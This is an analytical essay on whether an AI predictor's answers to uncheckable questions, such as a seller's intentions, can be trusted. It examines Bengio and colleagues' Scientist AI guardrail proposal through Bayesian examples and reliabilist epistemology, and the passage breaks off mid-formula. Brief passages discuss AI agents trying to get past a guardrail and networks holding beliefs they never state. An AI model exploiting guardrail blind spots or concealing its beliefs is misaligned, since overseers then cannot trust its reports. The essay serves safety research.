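# The shared-mechanism argument for trusting an AI's answers to questions nobody can check

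## The argument and what it assumes

According to the shared-mechanism argument, an AI system's answers to questions nobody can check deserve much the same trust as the many answers people have checked and found good, because one procedure produces them all. The argument matters most for the Scientist AI, a design that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes as a safer alternative to AI agents. Such a system would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would pursue no goals of its own.

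Suppose a buyer is waiting for a late parcel from an online seller who has stopped replying to messages. The buyer asks an AI system whether the parcel will arrive by the end of the month and whether the seller ever meant to send it. At the end of the month the buyer will know whether the parcel arrived, but nothing will settle what the seller intended. A confession would help, but the seller would have reasons for making it, and the buyer would still have to judge whether it was true.

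A query is checked if somebody has compared its answer with the truth, or practicably could, as with the question about the parcel. The question about the seller is unchecked. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) draw a slightly different line, between what people could in principle observe or deduce from observations and unobservable things such as the "intentions, thoughts, or beliefs of agents", whose probability people can at best infer. Questions about unobservable things are all unchecked, but so are many questions about observable things. For example, anyone standing in a certain field on a certain day in 1450 could have seen whether it rained there, but nobody can find out now.

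### A small world model

To put a probability on either answer, the system needs a world model, meaning a set of hypotheses about how the world works. In a tiny example, 1,000 sellers have late parcels. Of these, 100 are cheats who never meant to send anything and never do, and 900 are honest. 80 of the cheats stop replying to messages, and so do 180 of the honest sellers, because they are disorganised. An honest seller's late parcel arrives by the end of the month nine times in ten, whether or not the seller replies.

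Before anyone looks at the messages, the probability that a seller is a cheat is 10%. This is the prior. Silence narrows the field to 260 sellers, of whom 80 are cheats, and the probability rises to 80/260, or 31%. This is the posterior, the probability after taking the evidence into account. Bayes' rule is the same count written as a formula:

P(cheat given silence) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

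Calculating the probability that the parcel arrives takes one more step. Of the 260 silent sellers, 180 are honest, and 162 of their parcels arrive, so the probability is 162/260, or about 62%. An inference procedure is any method that turns a world model, data and a query into a probability. Here the procedure is counting. The shared-mechanism argument is appealing largely because counting works the same way whether or not anyone later finds out the answer.

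A Scientist AI would do this on an enormous scale. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues want it to weigh many competing theories of the world, with a prior that favours short ones. Ten extra bits of description make a theory about a thousand times less probable before any evidence is considered. The AI would answer a query by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by their posteriors.

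People usually score such answers by their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a system gives some parcels a 62% chance of arriving and 62% of them arrive, it is calibrated on those parcels. But calibration is measured over a batch of answers, so a system can score well overall while being wrong about a group within the batch. In the example, 810 of the 1,000 late parcels arrive. A system that ignored the messages and always answered "81%" would be perfectly calibrated over the whole batch, but its estimate would be 19 points too high for parcels from silent sellers.

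### The argument in three premises

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. One procedure produces the system's answer to every query.
2. That procedure has been reliable on the checked queries.
3. Nothing that separates checked from unchecked queries affects how reliable the procedure is.

Therefore the procedure is reliable on the unchecked queries too.

People can investigate premise 1 by studying the system and premise 2 by studying its record, without learning what the seller intended. But premise 3 is about queries for which there is no record, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

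Image classifiers show how badly the argument can fail. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, describes a 2019 experiment in which Alcorn and colleagues showed a vision model pictures of vehicles. The model labelled the vehicles perfectly in their usual poses, but when the experimenters rotated them, it got 97% of the possible poses wrong. It labelled an overturned school bus a snowplow and, with high confidence, a scooter doing a wheelie a parachute. A single network produced all these labels, so premise 1 was true. Premise 2 was also true for anyone who had tried only the usual poses.

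Still, people reason this way all the time, often rightly. They trust a pocket calculator to multiply two eight-digit numbers without checking the result by hand. Engineers know how the circuit carries digits and that carrying is no harder to get right in the eighth place than in the second. That knowledge supports premise 3 for the calculator far better than a long list of correct small sums would.

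Training an ordinary probabilistic model to answer questions about a variable requires examples of that variable, and there are none for hidden causes such as intentions. This may be an important difference between intentions and things we can check, and Bengio raised it himself in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. (ELK, "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of getting a model's answers to reflect what it has worked out internally.) He proposes to get around the lack of examples by having the system learn to express hidden causes in the same natural language it uses for everything else.

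### Wrong sums and wrong numbers

A system can get the seller wrong by doing its sums badly, or by doing good sums with bad numbers. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, keep three quantities apart that help to make this precise. Q is the system's answer, P<sub>n</sub> is the posterior given the n observations in its data, and P* is the true probability. For the silent seller, P* is the share of cheats among all sellers for whom the same evidence holds. The triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, then gives

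|Q − P*| ≤ |Q − P<sub>n</sub>| + |P<sub>n</sub> − P*|

The distance from Q to P<sub>n</sub> is the inference error. The distance from P<sub>n</sub> to P* is the model error.

Inference error exists because exact inference takes too much computation. The 2025 paper uses wet grass as its example. It is easy to state how likely the grass is to be wet if it is raining. Working out how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet means summing over everything else that could have wetted it, including sprinklers that nobody mentioned, and the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. The proposed remedy is amortized inference, which means training a neural network once, with a great deal of computation, so that it can then give approximate posteriors in a single pass. More computing power should bring that network closer to the posterior but, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge,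 it does not bring the posterior closer to the truth. The posterior can be wrong because there is too little data, the prior is bad, or the world model is misspecified, meaning that none of its hypotheses is correct.

Now suppose the small world model leaves out the fact that some sellers who meant to keep the money post the goods once the buyer complains loudly enough. In reality, 60% of the silent sellers never meant to send anything, but 40% of their parcels arrive anyway, compared with 95% of parcels from the other silent sellers. The overall share that arrives is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.62, the same 62% that the faulty model predicts. Suppose also that the network's arithmetic is off by four percentage points on each question.

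| Query | System's answer | Posterior | True probability | Inference error | Model error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the parcel arrive? (checked) | 58% | 62% | 62% | 4 points | 0 points | 4 points |
| Did the seller never mean to send it? (unchecked) | 35% | 31% | 60% | 4 points | 29 points | 25 points |

On the unchecked query, the errors of 4 and 29 points have opposite signs, so they partly cancel and leave a total error of 25 points. A buyer who tracked a thousand parcels would find the system slightly pessimistic about deliveries but would see no sign of the 25-point error.

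If the network uses the same kind of calculation for both queries, there is no obvious reason for it to do one worse, so the inference error could plausibly be similar for both. This is not certain, and the 2025 paper accepts that a network with finite resources cannot compute the most accurate answer to every query. Model error depends instead on which facts about sellers the world model has wrong and how heavily each query relies on them, so better calculation does not reduce it.

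### What "the same mechanism" can mean

So far "one procedure" has been left undefined. It can mean at least three things, and some of them support premise 3 much more than others.

Two answers share a rule if the designers intend the same method to produce both. In the Scientist AI proposal, all answers share a rule because training has the same target for every query, the posterior. But two answers can share a rule even if the system follows it correctly for only one of them, just as two pupils can both attempt long division and only one get it right.

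Two answers share weights, the numbers in a network that training adjusts, if the same trained network produces both. This is true of practically any two answers from the same chatbot, so it is easy to verify but establishes little. The network could use some connections to work out delivery dates from evidence and others to reproduce what people usually write about dishonest sellers, depending on how the question is worded.

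Two answers share a computation if the network goes through the same internal steps to reach both. This is the sense we want, because if the steps that led to 58% for the parcel also led to 35% for the seller, then a thousand checked parcels have tested the steps behind the seller answer too. But a system's design does not guarantee that its answers share steps. In the 2026 paper, the symbol Q covers both answers that come straight from the network and answers that the system averages over explanations proposed by a second component, so a single "Predictor" already has two routes to an answer. The 2025 paper also predicts that a system with limited computing power will use different theories in different places, such as quantum physics for small molecules, chemistry for larger ones and biology for living things. Good results in chemistry would then be weak evidence about the system's answers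 in biology.

Either sense of "shared mechanism" leaves one premise hard to support. If it means shared weights, premise 1 is nearly trivial, but premise 3 has almost no support. Premise 3 becomes believable, at least for inference error, if it means a shared computation, but premise 1 is then a hard empirical claim. Anyone who supports premise 1 by pointing to the weights and then defends premise 3 as if the computation were the same has switched senses partway through the argument.

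### The generality problem

Philosophers encountered this difficulty earlier with human beliefs. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified by the reliability of the process that produced it, a view called reliabilism. By a process he meant an operation that maps inputs to outputs. He pointed out that only a type of process, not a single run of it, can have a property such as producing truths 80% of the time. He also recognized that a type's reliability depends partly on how broadly one describes it, and that a type so narrow that it occurs only once must be either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable.

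Conee and Feldman's *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) developed this into a full objection. In their example, Smith looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and comes to believe that there is a maple nearby. The process that produced his belief was a case of forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable, and of recognising a maple by its distinctive leaves, which is more reliable. It was also a case of identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people are generally bad at, although Smith could see through the window. The process belongs to endless types, each with its own success rate, and nothing about the event itself determines which type is the relevant one.

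The answer about the seller also belongs to several types: "answers from this network", "answers about sellers" and "answers about people's intentions". People can collect a record for the broad types but not for answers about intentions. The shared-mechanism argument therefore assumes that the record for a broad type is the right one to judge this answer by, and that assumption needs a reason.

Looking inside the system might supply the reason, but it won't necessarily do so. Conee and Feldman argue against the hope that psychology will discover the one type of process at work in Smith's head, using the example of a pot of water boiling at sea level. It is physically accurate to describe what happened in the pot as the boiling of water at sea-level pressure, the boiling of water, or the boiling of a liquid. They called the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

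The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008, revised 2021) surveys replies to this claim. Jack Lyons's carries over best to AI. He identifies a process by its algorithm and the parameters that affect how it runs, as lighting affects vision. Goldman later replied that people often manage without a precise description. Someone who watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots can conclude that she has a reliable way of shooting without being able to describe it. That seems right for similar shots, but much less so for shots from the far end of the court. Buijsman, writing about AI systems, would measure reliability only over inputs similar to the actual one, taking into account what the belief is about. On his view, a record on parcels counts towards a verdict on intentions only if the two are alike in the right respects, so the argument again depends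 on premise 3.

A spring scale illustrates the point more simply. Somebody hangs a 1 kg weight on it a thousand times, and it reads 1 kg every time. Then they hang a 20 kg sack on it. The spring is the same, and the dial still converts millimetres of stretch into kilograms. But a spring stretches in proportion to its load only up to a limit, and past that limit the metal gives way and the scale reads too high. In Lyons's terms, the load is a parameter. Another thousand trials at 1 kg would not show whether the scale is accurate at 20 kg. It would help to know the limit of the steel, to try 5 kg and 10 kg, or to open the case and watch the coils. The best test would be to hang a known 20 kg weight on the scale.

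### What different kinds of evidence can test

Nothing can check an answer about the seller's intentions the way a 20 kg weight checks a scale, so the evidence has to be indirect, and each kind of evidence bears on a different part of the argument. Mathematical results can show what a network's answers would be if training reached its target, and therefore how far inference error could shrink, but not whether a real network has reached that target. They can also identify questions that no amount of data would settle.

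Experiments on small networks test that directly. Researchers pick problems for which they can calculate the posterior themselves, keep some queries out of training, and measure the network's inference error on those. The held-out queries stand in for queries nobody can check, except that the researchers know the answers. The limitation is that the networks and the problems are tiny.

Studies of the insides of language models can provide evidence about whether a model uses the same computation on familiar and unfamiliar questions, since they can trace which parts of the network are active on each. Detectors for unusual computation compare the network's internal activity on a new query with its activity on a trusted set, which contains examples people know it handles correctly, and flag the answer if the two look different. A detector that worked would test premise 1 separately for each answer,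 without anyone having to describe the normal computation first.

Some systems compute probabilities with an inference engine, a separate program that applies known rules to a written-out world model. Anybody can read the code and confirm that the same procedure handles both kinds of query. Premise 1 is then true by construction, for both a shared rule and a shared computation. Most of the remaining doubt is about the world model, which was the source of the 29 points.

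## How the Scientist AI proposal derives reliability on unobservable statements

A Scientist AI would have no verified examples of intentions to learn from, but Bengio and colleagues want it to answer questions about intentions because its first job would be to act as a guardrail on AI agents. It would estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm, which will often depend on what somebody intends, and block the action if the risk was too high.

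The design in their 2026 paper has three stages. Software first rewrites the raw data as statements that are either true or false. A neural network, the Predictor, then learns to give the probability of any such statement in any context. Finally, the scaffold, which is ordinary program code around the Predictor, decides whether to release each answer. Queries are in natural language, so "The seller never meant to send the parcel" is as valid a query as "The parcel arrived by 31 October".

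Training must not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, which is why the designers call it disinterested. They also use "honest" in a narrow sense. An honest answer is as close to the posterior as the network can get and is not biased by any preference about the outcome, but it can still be wrong.

### Facts and claims

The rewriting stage, or contextualization, sorts every record into two categories. Factual observations are measurements, outputs of programs that somebody has run, and proven statements. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. For example, a courier's scan of a delivered parcel could be recorded as a fact. A seller's message "I posted it on Monday" would become "The seller wrote on 14 October that he had posted it on Monday", which is true even if he was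 lying. The paper's example is the Flat Earth Society, which stated in its FAQ in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The training data would record that the society made this claim, and the Predictor would have to estimate the probability that the claim is true.

An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, so if someone asks it about a seller's motives, it tends to answer as a person would. A Scientist AI would accept separate questions about what people would say of the seller and what is true of him. But its training data would hardly ever use the factual form for intentions. Bengio said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that on subjects such as psychology, history and what people actually want, there are usually only communication acts, which often contradict each other. The 2026 paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no algorithm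 for it.

### Putting the hidden fact to work

The proposal solves this by making the network use the factual form even for statements that have not been verified. If a communication act asserts X, then "X is true" must be one of the latent variables that the system uses to explain that act (Requirement 4.6 in the paper). A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that the system infers from the observations it would explain. A second component, the Explainer, proposes other candidates, such as "The seller is in hospital" or "The seller has done this before", but the Predictor supplies all the probabilities.

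A simplified calculation shows how this could train an answer that nobody can mark. Let M be the fact that the seller wrote "I posted it on Monday", and let X be the claim that he did post it. The rules of probability require that

P(M) = P(M given X) × P(X) + P(M given not X) × P(not X)

Suppose the Predictor gives X a probability of 50%, and gives M a probability of 80% if X is true and 20% if X is false. Then its overall probability for M is 50%. Because M is in the data, training raises that probability, and one way to do so is to raise the probability of X. Training can therefore change the network's answer about X even though no record states whether X is true.

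One message is weak evidence, since cheats write such things too. Hidden facts become more useful when they explain many records. Suppose five other buyers write that this seller took their money and sent nothing, and that each complaint is 18 times likelier if the seller is a cheat than if he is honest. If the complaints are independent, they multiply the odds that he is a cheat by 18<sup>5</sup>, or about 1.9 million, so odds of 1 to 9 become about 210,000 to 1. A prior that favours short theories also favours the theory that he is a cheat, because it is shorter than one that gives a separate reason for each of the five complaints.

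This gives the shared-mechanism argument some support. When the system averages over explanations, it computes its answer to a checked query from its answers to unchecked ones. In the small world model, the 62% chance that the parcel would arrive came from a 31% chance that the silent seller was a cheat, whose parcels never arrive, and a 69% chance that he was honest, in which case nine parcels in ten arrive. If the system had put the chance that he was a cheat at 60% and changed nothing else, its answer about the parcel would have been 36%, and a few dozen deliveries would have exposed the mistake. Bengio and colleagues rely on the same effect in training, where errors in the final prediction lead to corrections in the latent statements behind it.

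### Why the words should keep their meaning

None of this ensures that a hidden variable represents what people take the sentence attached to it to mean. A network could learn a variable that helps it predict messages and parcels, and attach it to the sentence "The seller never meant to send it", even though the variable tracks something else, such as whether the seller will be rude.

The reply in the 2026 paper is that the data constrain the meaning. The words that name the latent fact are also the words people use to make the claim, and they appear in paraphrases, translations, contradictions and arguments, sometimes next to measurements. A single representation that fits all these uses is the most compact way to encode the data. A representation with a divergent hidden meaning would take extra bits to describe and would have to offset them by predicting the data better.

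This part of the case rests on two assumptions. Assumption 4.10 is that theories containing facts about the world, as well as facts about who said what, will come to dominate the posterior. The designers argue that beliefs mostly result from the state of the world, and that facts constrain each other in a way that claims do not. A parcel cannot have arrived without anybody sending it, but it can be true that one person wrote that it arrived and another wrote that nobody sent it. Assumption 4.11 is that the Predictor will have "semantic coverage", meaning it won't confidently exclude the intended reading of a sentence unless the data rule that reading out. If "meant to send it" could refer to either a firm plan or a vague hope, the ambiguity should move the probability away from 0 and 1.

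The anchoring argument is more convincing for "arrived" than for "meant to". "Arrived" appears alongside scans and signed receipts, while "meant to" appears mostly alongside other words and the behaviour that people take as a sign of intention. People learn "meant to" from much the same evidence, so a model may be able to learn it too. But a variable that stood for "a sensible person who knew all this would say that the seller meant to cheat" would fit nearly all the same text. The two readings give different answers when a seller is good enough to fool sensible people, and the text is least helpful in those cases. Which reading takes fewer bits is an empirical question. The designers present both assumptions as premises that rest on informal arguments and need testing.

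### Mechanisms in the world

The proposal explicitly requires shared mechanisms, but these are mechanisms in the world. In a causal model, a variable's mechanism is the function that determines its value from its causes and some random noise. Requirement 3.32 is that every variable about the future has exactly the same mechanism as some variable about the past. Under this requirement, whether a parcel arrives in December depends on the seller, the courier and luck in the same way as it did in March. New data can change the system's estimate of the mechanism but not the mechanism itself, because the proposal assumes that causal laws do not change over time.

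This requirement helps less with intentions than one might hope, because the "past" variables include the hidden causes of the data as well as the data. The mechanism behind a future seller's intentions may only have to match the mechanism behind a past seller's intentions, which nobody observed either. The requirement therefore lets us apply knowledge of the past to the future, but not knowledge from checked queries to unchecked ones. It also doesn't specify how the network calculates its answers, so the network can use quite different steps to answer questions about two variables that have the same mechanism in the world.

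### Epistemic caution

The formal results concern a property that Bengio and colleagues call epistemic caution. Roughly, a cautious Predictor almost never gives a confident answer that the posterior doesn't support. For a given value of a parameter ρ (rho), a query counts as a failure if the Predictor's answer is above 1 − ρ/2 while the posterior is below 1 − ρ, or if the answer is below ρ/2 while the posterior is above ρ. With ρ at 0.1, the Predictor fails if it answers above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if the share of failures among the queries it receives shrinks towards zero as training continues, whatever the value of ρ.

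Here are four possible answers to the question of whether the seller never meant to send the parcel, with ρ at 0.1:

| System's answer | Posterior | True probability | Failure of caution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 31% | 60% | Yes |
| 35% | 31% | 60% | No |
| 35% | 99% | 99% | No |
| 3% | 4% | 60% | No |

The definition only penalises unwarranted confidence, so an answer of 35% passes even when the posterior is 99%. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio presents this asymmetry as an advantage. He accepts that the system may be able to deduce things without revealing them, so people learn little from "I don't know". But when it confidently calls something true or false, he says, "you can trust it", at least in the limit of ample data and computing power. He considers this enough for a guardrail, because people can refuse any action that the system is unsure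 about.

That is reasonable for statements that follow from the records with certainty, since they must be true if the records are. Bengio has these statements in mind at this point in the talk. For other statements, an answer can pass even though it is confident and badly wrong. The 3% answer in the last row passes because the posterior is badly wrong too.

### From the seller to the posterior

A second result, Proposition 4.16, covers statements that are observable and deducible from the observed data. If statements are sorted into True, False and Unknown by whether their probability is near 1, near 0 or in between, then with enough data and computation the Predictor's sorting can come arbitrarily close to the ideal posterior's. "The seller never meant to send it" is not deducible in this way, and the designers acknowledge that most statements are not.

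The proposal therefore replaces the question of whether an unobservable statement is true with a question about its posterior probability. Given the prior and the data, the posterior is a definite number, even for something nobody can observe. "The posterior probability that the seller never meant to send the parcel is between 25% and 40%" is therefore definitely true or false, and enough computation would settle it. In the small world model, counting gives 80/260, or about 31%, so the statement is true. Remark 4.17 in the paper applies this approach to unobservable matters in general, with intentions as its example.

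Claim 4.18 then adds a safety margin. If the system's answer is never more than four percentage points from the posterior, an answer between 29% and 36% guarantees a posterior between 25% and 40%. The system's answer about the silent seller was 35%, which is within the required range. But the true probability was 60%, so a buyer who relied on the interval would badly underestimate the chance that the seller was a cheat, even though every step in the derivation is valid.

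The new question is also harder to check than it sounds. In a toy example with a thousand sellers, anyone can find the answer by counting. But Bengio and colleagues accept that exact calculation is infeasible for a prior over all the causal models that people can write down as programs. So in practice, the proposal replaces an uncheckable question about a seller's mind with one about a calculation that nobody can carry out. This still helps, because researchers can build small worlds in which they can do the calculation and see how close a network gets to the result.

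### The convergence assumption

Proposition 4.14 is that the Predictor will be epistemically cautious. The proof relies on Assumption 4.13, which is that the share of deployment queries with a gap between the answer and the posterior above any fixed size goes to zero as training goes on. A failure at ρ = 0.1 requires a gap of more than five points, so the share of queries with such failures also goes to zero.

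The deployment queries are whatever people and programs ask the system after training, including questions about intentions. The assumption is therefore that the network gets close to the posterior on unchecked queries as well as checked ones. This is the part of premise 3 that concerns inference error, so using the proposition to support it would be circular. The proof adds that a network close to the posterior is seldom overconfident relative to it.

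The main support for the assumption is the training objective, which the designers require to have a unique minimum where every answer equals the posterior. But whether a finite network reaches that minimum, and whether its answers about intentions approach the posterior as quickly as its answers about parcels, depends on how training goes.

Even if the assumption holds, it concerns the share of large errors across all queries. Suppose that only 0.1% of answers are more than five points off, and that questions about intentions make up 0.2% of the total. Then half of the answers about intentions could be that far off. Further training would eventually reduce this share too, but nobody can tell when from the overall average, because almost all the questions in it are about other things.

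An agent trying to get past a guardrail partly determines which questions the guardrail must answer, because it chooses the actions being judged. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a completely adversarial contest is "hopeless" for an imperfect guardrail. He would train the agent and the guardrail together, so that training never pushes the agent towards actions on which the guardrail is unreliable. The 2026 paper leaves such agents to future work.

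### What observable things can settle

The proposal requires the data to be sufficiently informative, rather than to include examples of intentions. Requirement 3.16 states this in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. As the dataset grows, it must eventually reveal as much about the causal model as all the observable variables would. This assumes a lot, since many observable things go unrecorded. But no dataset can reveal more than the observable variables contain, and that may not be enough to determine what the seller intended.

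Suppose two world models make the same predictions about everything anyone could observe, including, as before, that 62% of parcels arrive. The first is the small world model, in which 31% of silent sellers are cheats. In the second, 60% are cheats, but some of them give in to complaints and post the goods after all. Including this behaviour makes the second model ten bits longer to describe.

The first model then starts out about a thousand times more probable than the second, and stays so after a million parcels. The posterior for the seller stays at 31%, even if the second model is the true one. In that case the 31% subtotal is wrong, but errors in the delivery rates for cheats and for honest sellers hide the mistake. This happens even though the calculation is correct and the true model is among the hypotheses, a condition called realizability that the proposal requires. The training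 objective has a single best answer here only because the prior favors one of two models that fit the data equally well.

If both models were equally short, the posterior would be about 45%, and a cautious guardrail might well block the deal. The designers hope that when the evidence doesn't settle whether a hazard exists, the posterior will reflect that uncertainty and the system will err on the side of blocking. This works as long as the prior doesn't favour the reassuring explanation too heavily. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees are relative to the posterior, not the truth, and that their theorems don't establish whether the data are good enough for the posterior to reflect the hazards that matter.

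### Two routes to an answer

The Predictor can reach an answer by two routes, which the designers compare to fast and slow thinking in people. On the fast route, the network gives a probability in one pass. On the slow route, the Explainer proposes latent statements, the Predictor samples whether they are true, and the system averages the results.

For the parcel, the slow route might draw "The seller never meant to send it" as true in 31 samples out of 100 and false in 69. Averaging 0% for each of the 31 and 90% for each of the 69 gives 62%. Sampling error would typically put the result about four points off with 100 samples, and less than half a point off with 10,000. More samples won't help if the 31%, which is itself an answer from the Predictor, is wrong.

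The benefit of subtotals applies only to the slow route. On the fast route, the network might produce 62% for the parcel without using any estimate of the seller's intentions, and then checking a thousand parcels would not show how good that estimate is. Bengio and colleagues describe single passes through a network as "potentially incoherent and brittle out of distribution", meaning on inputs unlike the training data. Q stands for the final answer by either route, so the accuracy results don't distinguish between them. Before treating a good record on parcels as evidence that an answer about intentions is reliable, a user would need to know which route produced the record and which produced the new answer. A simple test would be to run both routes on the same queries and see how often they disagree.

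### Hidden knowledge and coordinated mistakes

The designers claim only a partial solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is finding out what a model has worked out internally. Their system must state its latent variables in ordinary language, and it uses the stated reasons to produce its answer. If the reasons didn't support the conclusion, the probabilities would be inconsistent and training would penalise the inconsistency. The designers concede that a network might also hold beliefs that it never puts into words.

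The proposal falls back on a separate safety argument about harms that would take many mistakes in the same direction. For example, suppose a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and a serious harm requires it to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. Suppose also that 1% of possible Predictors with a similar training loss would make any given one of these mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. Without assuming independence, the theorem bounds the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor by the product of two numbers: the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss before training, and the most that training can multiply such a fraction.

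A shared mechanism makes independent errors less plausible, because the more a system relies on one procedure, the more widely that procedure's mistakes spread, along with its successes. If the network uses one notion of "vulnerable person" in all 10,000 cases and that notion is faulty, it can get them all wrong. The relevant fraction could then be closer to 1% than to 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

Bengio and colleagues discuss such systematic misreadings in an appendix. They argue that a misreading which reliably led to harm would tend to conflict with paraphrases and entailments, and that training would not favour it for being harmful. Both points make such a misreading less likely, but neither shows by how much. The designers say they have not yet shown, for any specific scenario, that the fraction of dangerous Predictors is small. Their safety argument also excludes uncoordinated honest mistakes,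 so it would not cover the 25-point error about the seller.

### Drifting meanings and proposed tests

When asked after the talk which part of the programme might be hard, Bengio named the meaning of the latent variables. He has arguments that it should not drift, but said he could not "completely rule out" that it would. He suggested evaluations that compare how the system uses the latent statements with how a normal language model would use them. This would catch a system that gave an unusual meaning to "intend", but it would be much worse at catching one whose factual answers were predictions of what people would say, because a normal language model is also trained on what people say.

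To test the assumption that facts will dominate the explanations, the 2026 paper also proposes reading samples from the Explainer and comparing the system's answers to "X is true" with its answers to "Somebody claimed X" across many contexts. To test whether the words keep their meaning, researchers could change one detail of a query at a time. Rewording or translating a statement should not change its probability, and contradictory statements should not both get high probabilities.

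Failing these tests could show that the system is confused, but passing them would prove little about its intentions. A Predictor that always answered "What would a sensible person conclude?" instead of the question it was given could still be consistent across English and French.

The most informative proposal is to try the factual form on types of statement that appear in the training data mostly as claims. For example, researchers could remove every courier scan from the data, leaving only what buyers and sellers wrote about deliveries. They would train the system on the rest, ask it which parcels arrived, and compare its answers with the scans. To do well, the system would have to infer facts about deliveries after seeing only people's claims about them. This would come closer than any consistency test to checking the system against known answers. Intentions might still be harder to infer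 than deliveries, but failure on deliveries would be strong evidence against trusting the system's answers about intentions.

### Experiments so far

LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025 to build the Scientist AI, does not appear to have published any such test. In late November 2026, its research page listed one experimental study, along with a non-technical overview and the 2025 paper. The study tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and all of them could easily detect artificial disturbances to their own internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. But the study did not involve training a model on contextualized data or making it use latent truth variables.

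Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he wants to train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch, and also to fine-tune existing models on the new objective. Fine-tuning is cheaper, but he said that the mathematical guarantees currently require training from scratch. Good results from a fine-tuned model would also be harder to interpret, because the model would already have learned from ordinary text how people talk about intentions.

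Funding is less of an obstacle than it was. The Korea Times, in *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), reported that LawZero had received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). People will probably judge that guardrail on actions whose harm they can assess afterwards, which would add to the record on checked queries.

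## Correct inference from a wrong model

If training works perfectly and the Predictor's answer equals the posterior on every query, the only remaining error is model error. That error can still be small on checked queries and large on unchecked ones.

Each of the five complaints about the seller was 18 times more likely if he was a cheat, and together they raised the odds that he was one to about 210,000 to 1. But if four of the complainants were just repeating what the fifth had posted, the complaints count as one piece of evidence, and the odds are 2 to 1. Both calculations follow Bayes' rule, but they make different assumptions about where the complaints came from, and a good record on delivery dates does little to test those assumptions.

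### Where the posterior ends up

If the world model is misspecified, there is no correct hypothesis for the data to favour. The posterior instead moves towards the hypotheses that come closest to the truth, where the measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Let p(x) be the true probability of an observation x, and q(x) the probability that a hypothesis gives it. The divergence is

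D(p, q) = Σ p(x) × log<sub>2</sub>(p(x) / q(x))

with the sum running over all possible observations. It is zero if the hypothesis gives every observation its true probability, and positive otherwise. In plain terms, it is the average evidence, in bits, that each observation provides for the truth over the hypothesis.

Suppose that 81% of late parcels arrive, but a crude world model contains only two hypotheses, that 70% arrive and that 95% do. The true rate's divergence is 0.05 bits from the first hypothesis and 0.18 bits from the second. If the two start out equally probable and 81 of the first 100 parcels arrive, the odds in favour of 70% are about 11,000 to 1. More data will increase the system's confidence in a figure that is 11 points too low.

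In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966), Berk proved that the posterior eventually stays within a set of hypotheses, which he called the asymptotic carrier. The set can contain more than one hypothesis, and the posterior may keep shifting among them. In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012), Kleijn and van der Vaart credit Berk and describe the simplest case, in which the posterior shrinks to the single hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006), extends the result to models with infinitely many parameters, so a flexible model that still leaves out the truth behaves the same way.

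The sum in the formula covers only things that can appear in the data. A hypothesis about sellers also implies something about their intentions, but no term in the sum depends on it. The posterior therefore favours hypotheses that are close to the truth about messages and parcels. Whether these hypotheses are also close to the truth about intentions depends on how the world model connects intentions to messages and parcels, and that connection may be the part of the model that is wrong.

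### Intervals of the wrong width

A 95% credible interval is a range to which a Bayesian system's posterior gives a probability of 95%. If the model is correct and reasonably smooth, and there is plenty of data, such intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved that when the model is wrong, this rate can be off by any amount.

In their example, a model assumes that measurements scatter around an unknown average with a standard deviation of 1, but the real standard deviation is σ. After n measurements, the model's 95% interval extends 1.96/√n either side of the estimate, when it should extend 1.96σ/√n. If the measurements are delivery delays and their real standard deviation is three days instead of one, the interval contains the true average only about 49% of the time. If it is ten days, the interval contains the average 16% of the time. More data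 does not help, because the two widths shrink at the same rate.

This mistake is easy to find and fix, because anyone with the delivery records can measure how much the delays vary. The interval is also at least centred in the right place. But when the quantity is hidden, the interval can shrink around the wrong value, and there may be no records to check it against.

### A source and its copy

Two websites, A and B, each publish a verdict of "honest" or "cheat" on every seller in a large market. Half of the sellers are honest. Let T be the claim that a given seller is honest. Site A's verdict is right for 80% of honest sellers and 80% of cheats, and site B copies A.

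The world model has the right share of honest sellers, but it assumes that the two sites judge sellers independently and with the same unknown accuracy, a. All values of a between 50% and 100% start out equally probable.

Under these assumptions, both sites are right about a seller with probability a<sup>2</sup> and both are wrong with probability (1 − a)<sup>2</sup>, so they should agree on a share a<sup>2</sup> + (1 − a)<sup>2</sup> of sellers. In fact they always agree. The likelihood of n agreeing pairs of verdicts is proportional to

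[a<sup>2</sup> + (1 − a)<sup>2</sup>]<sup>n</sup>

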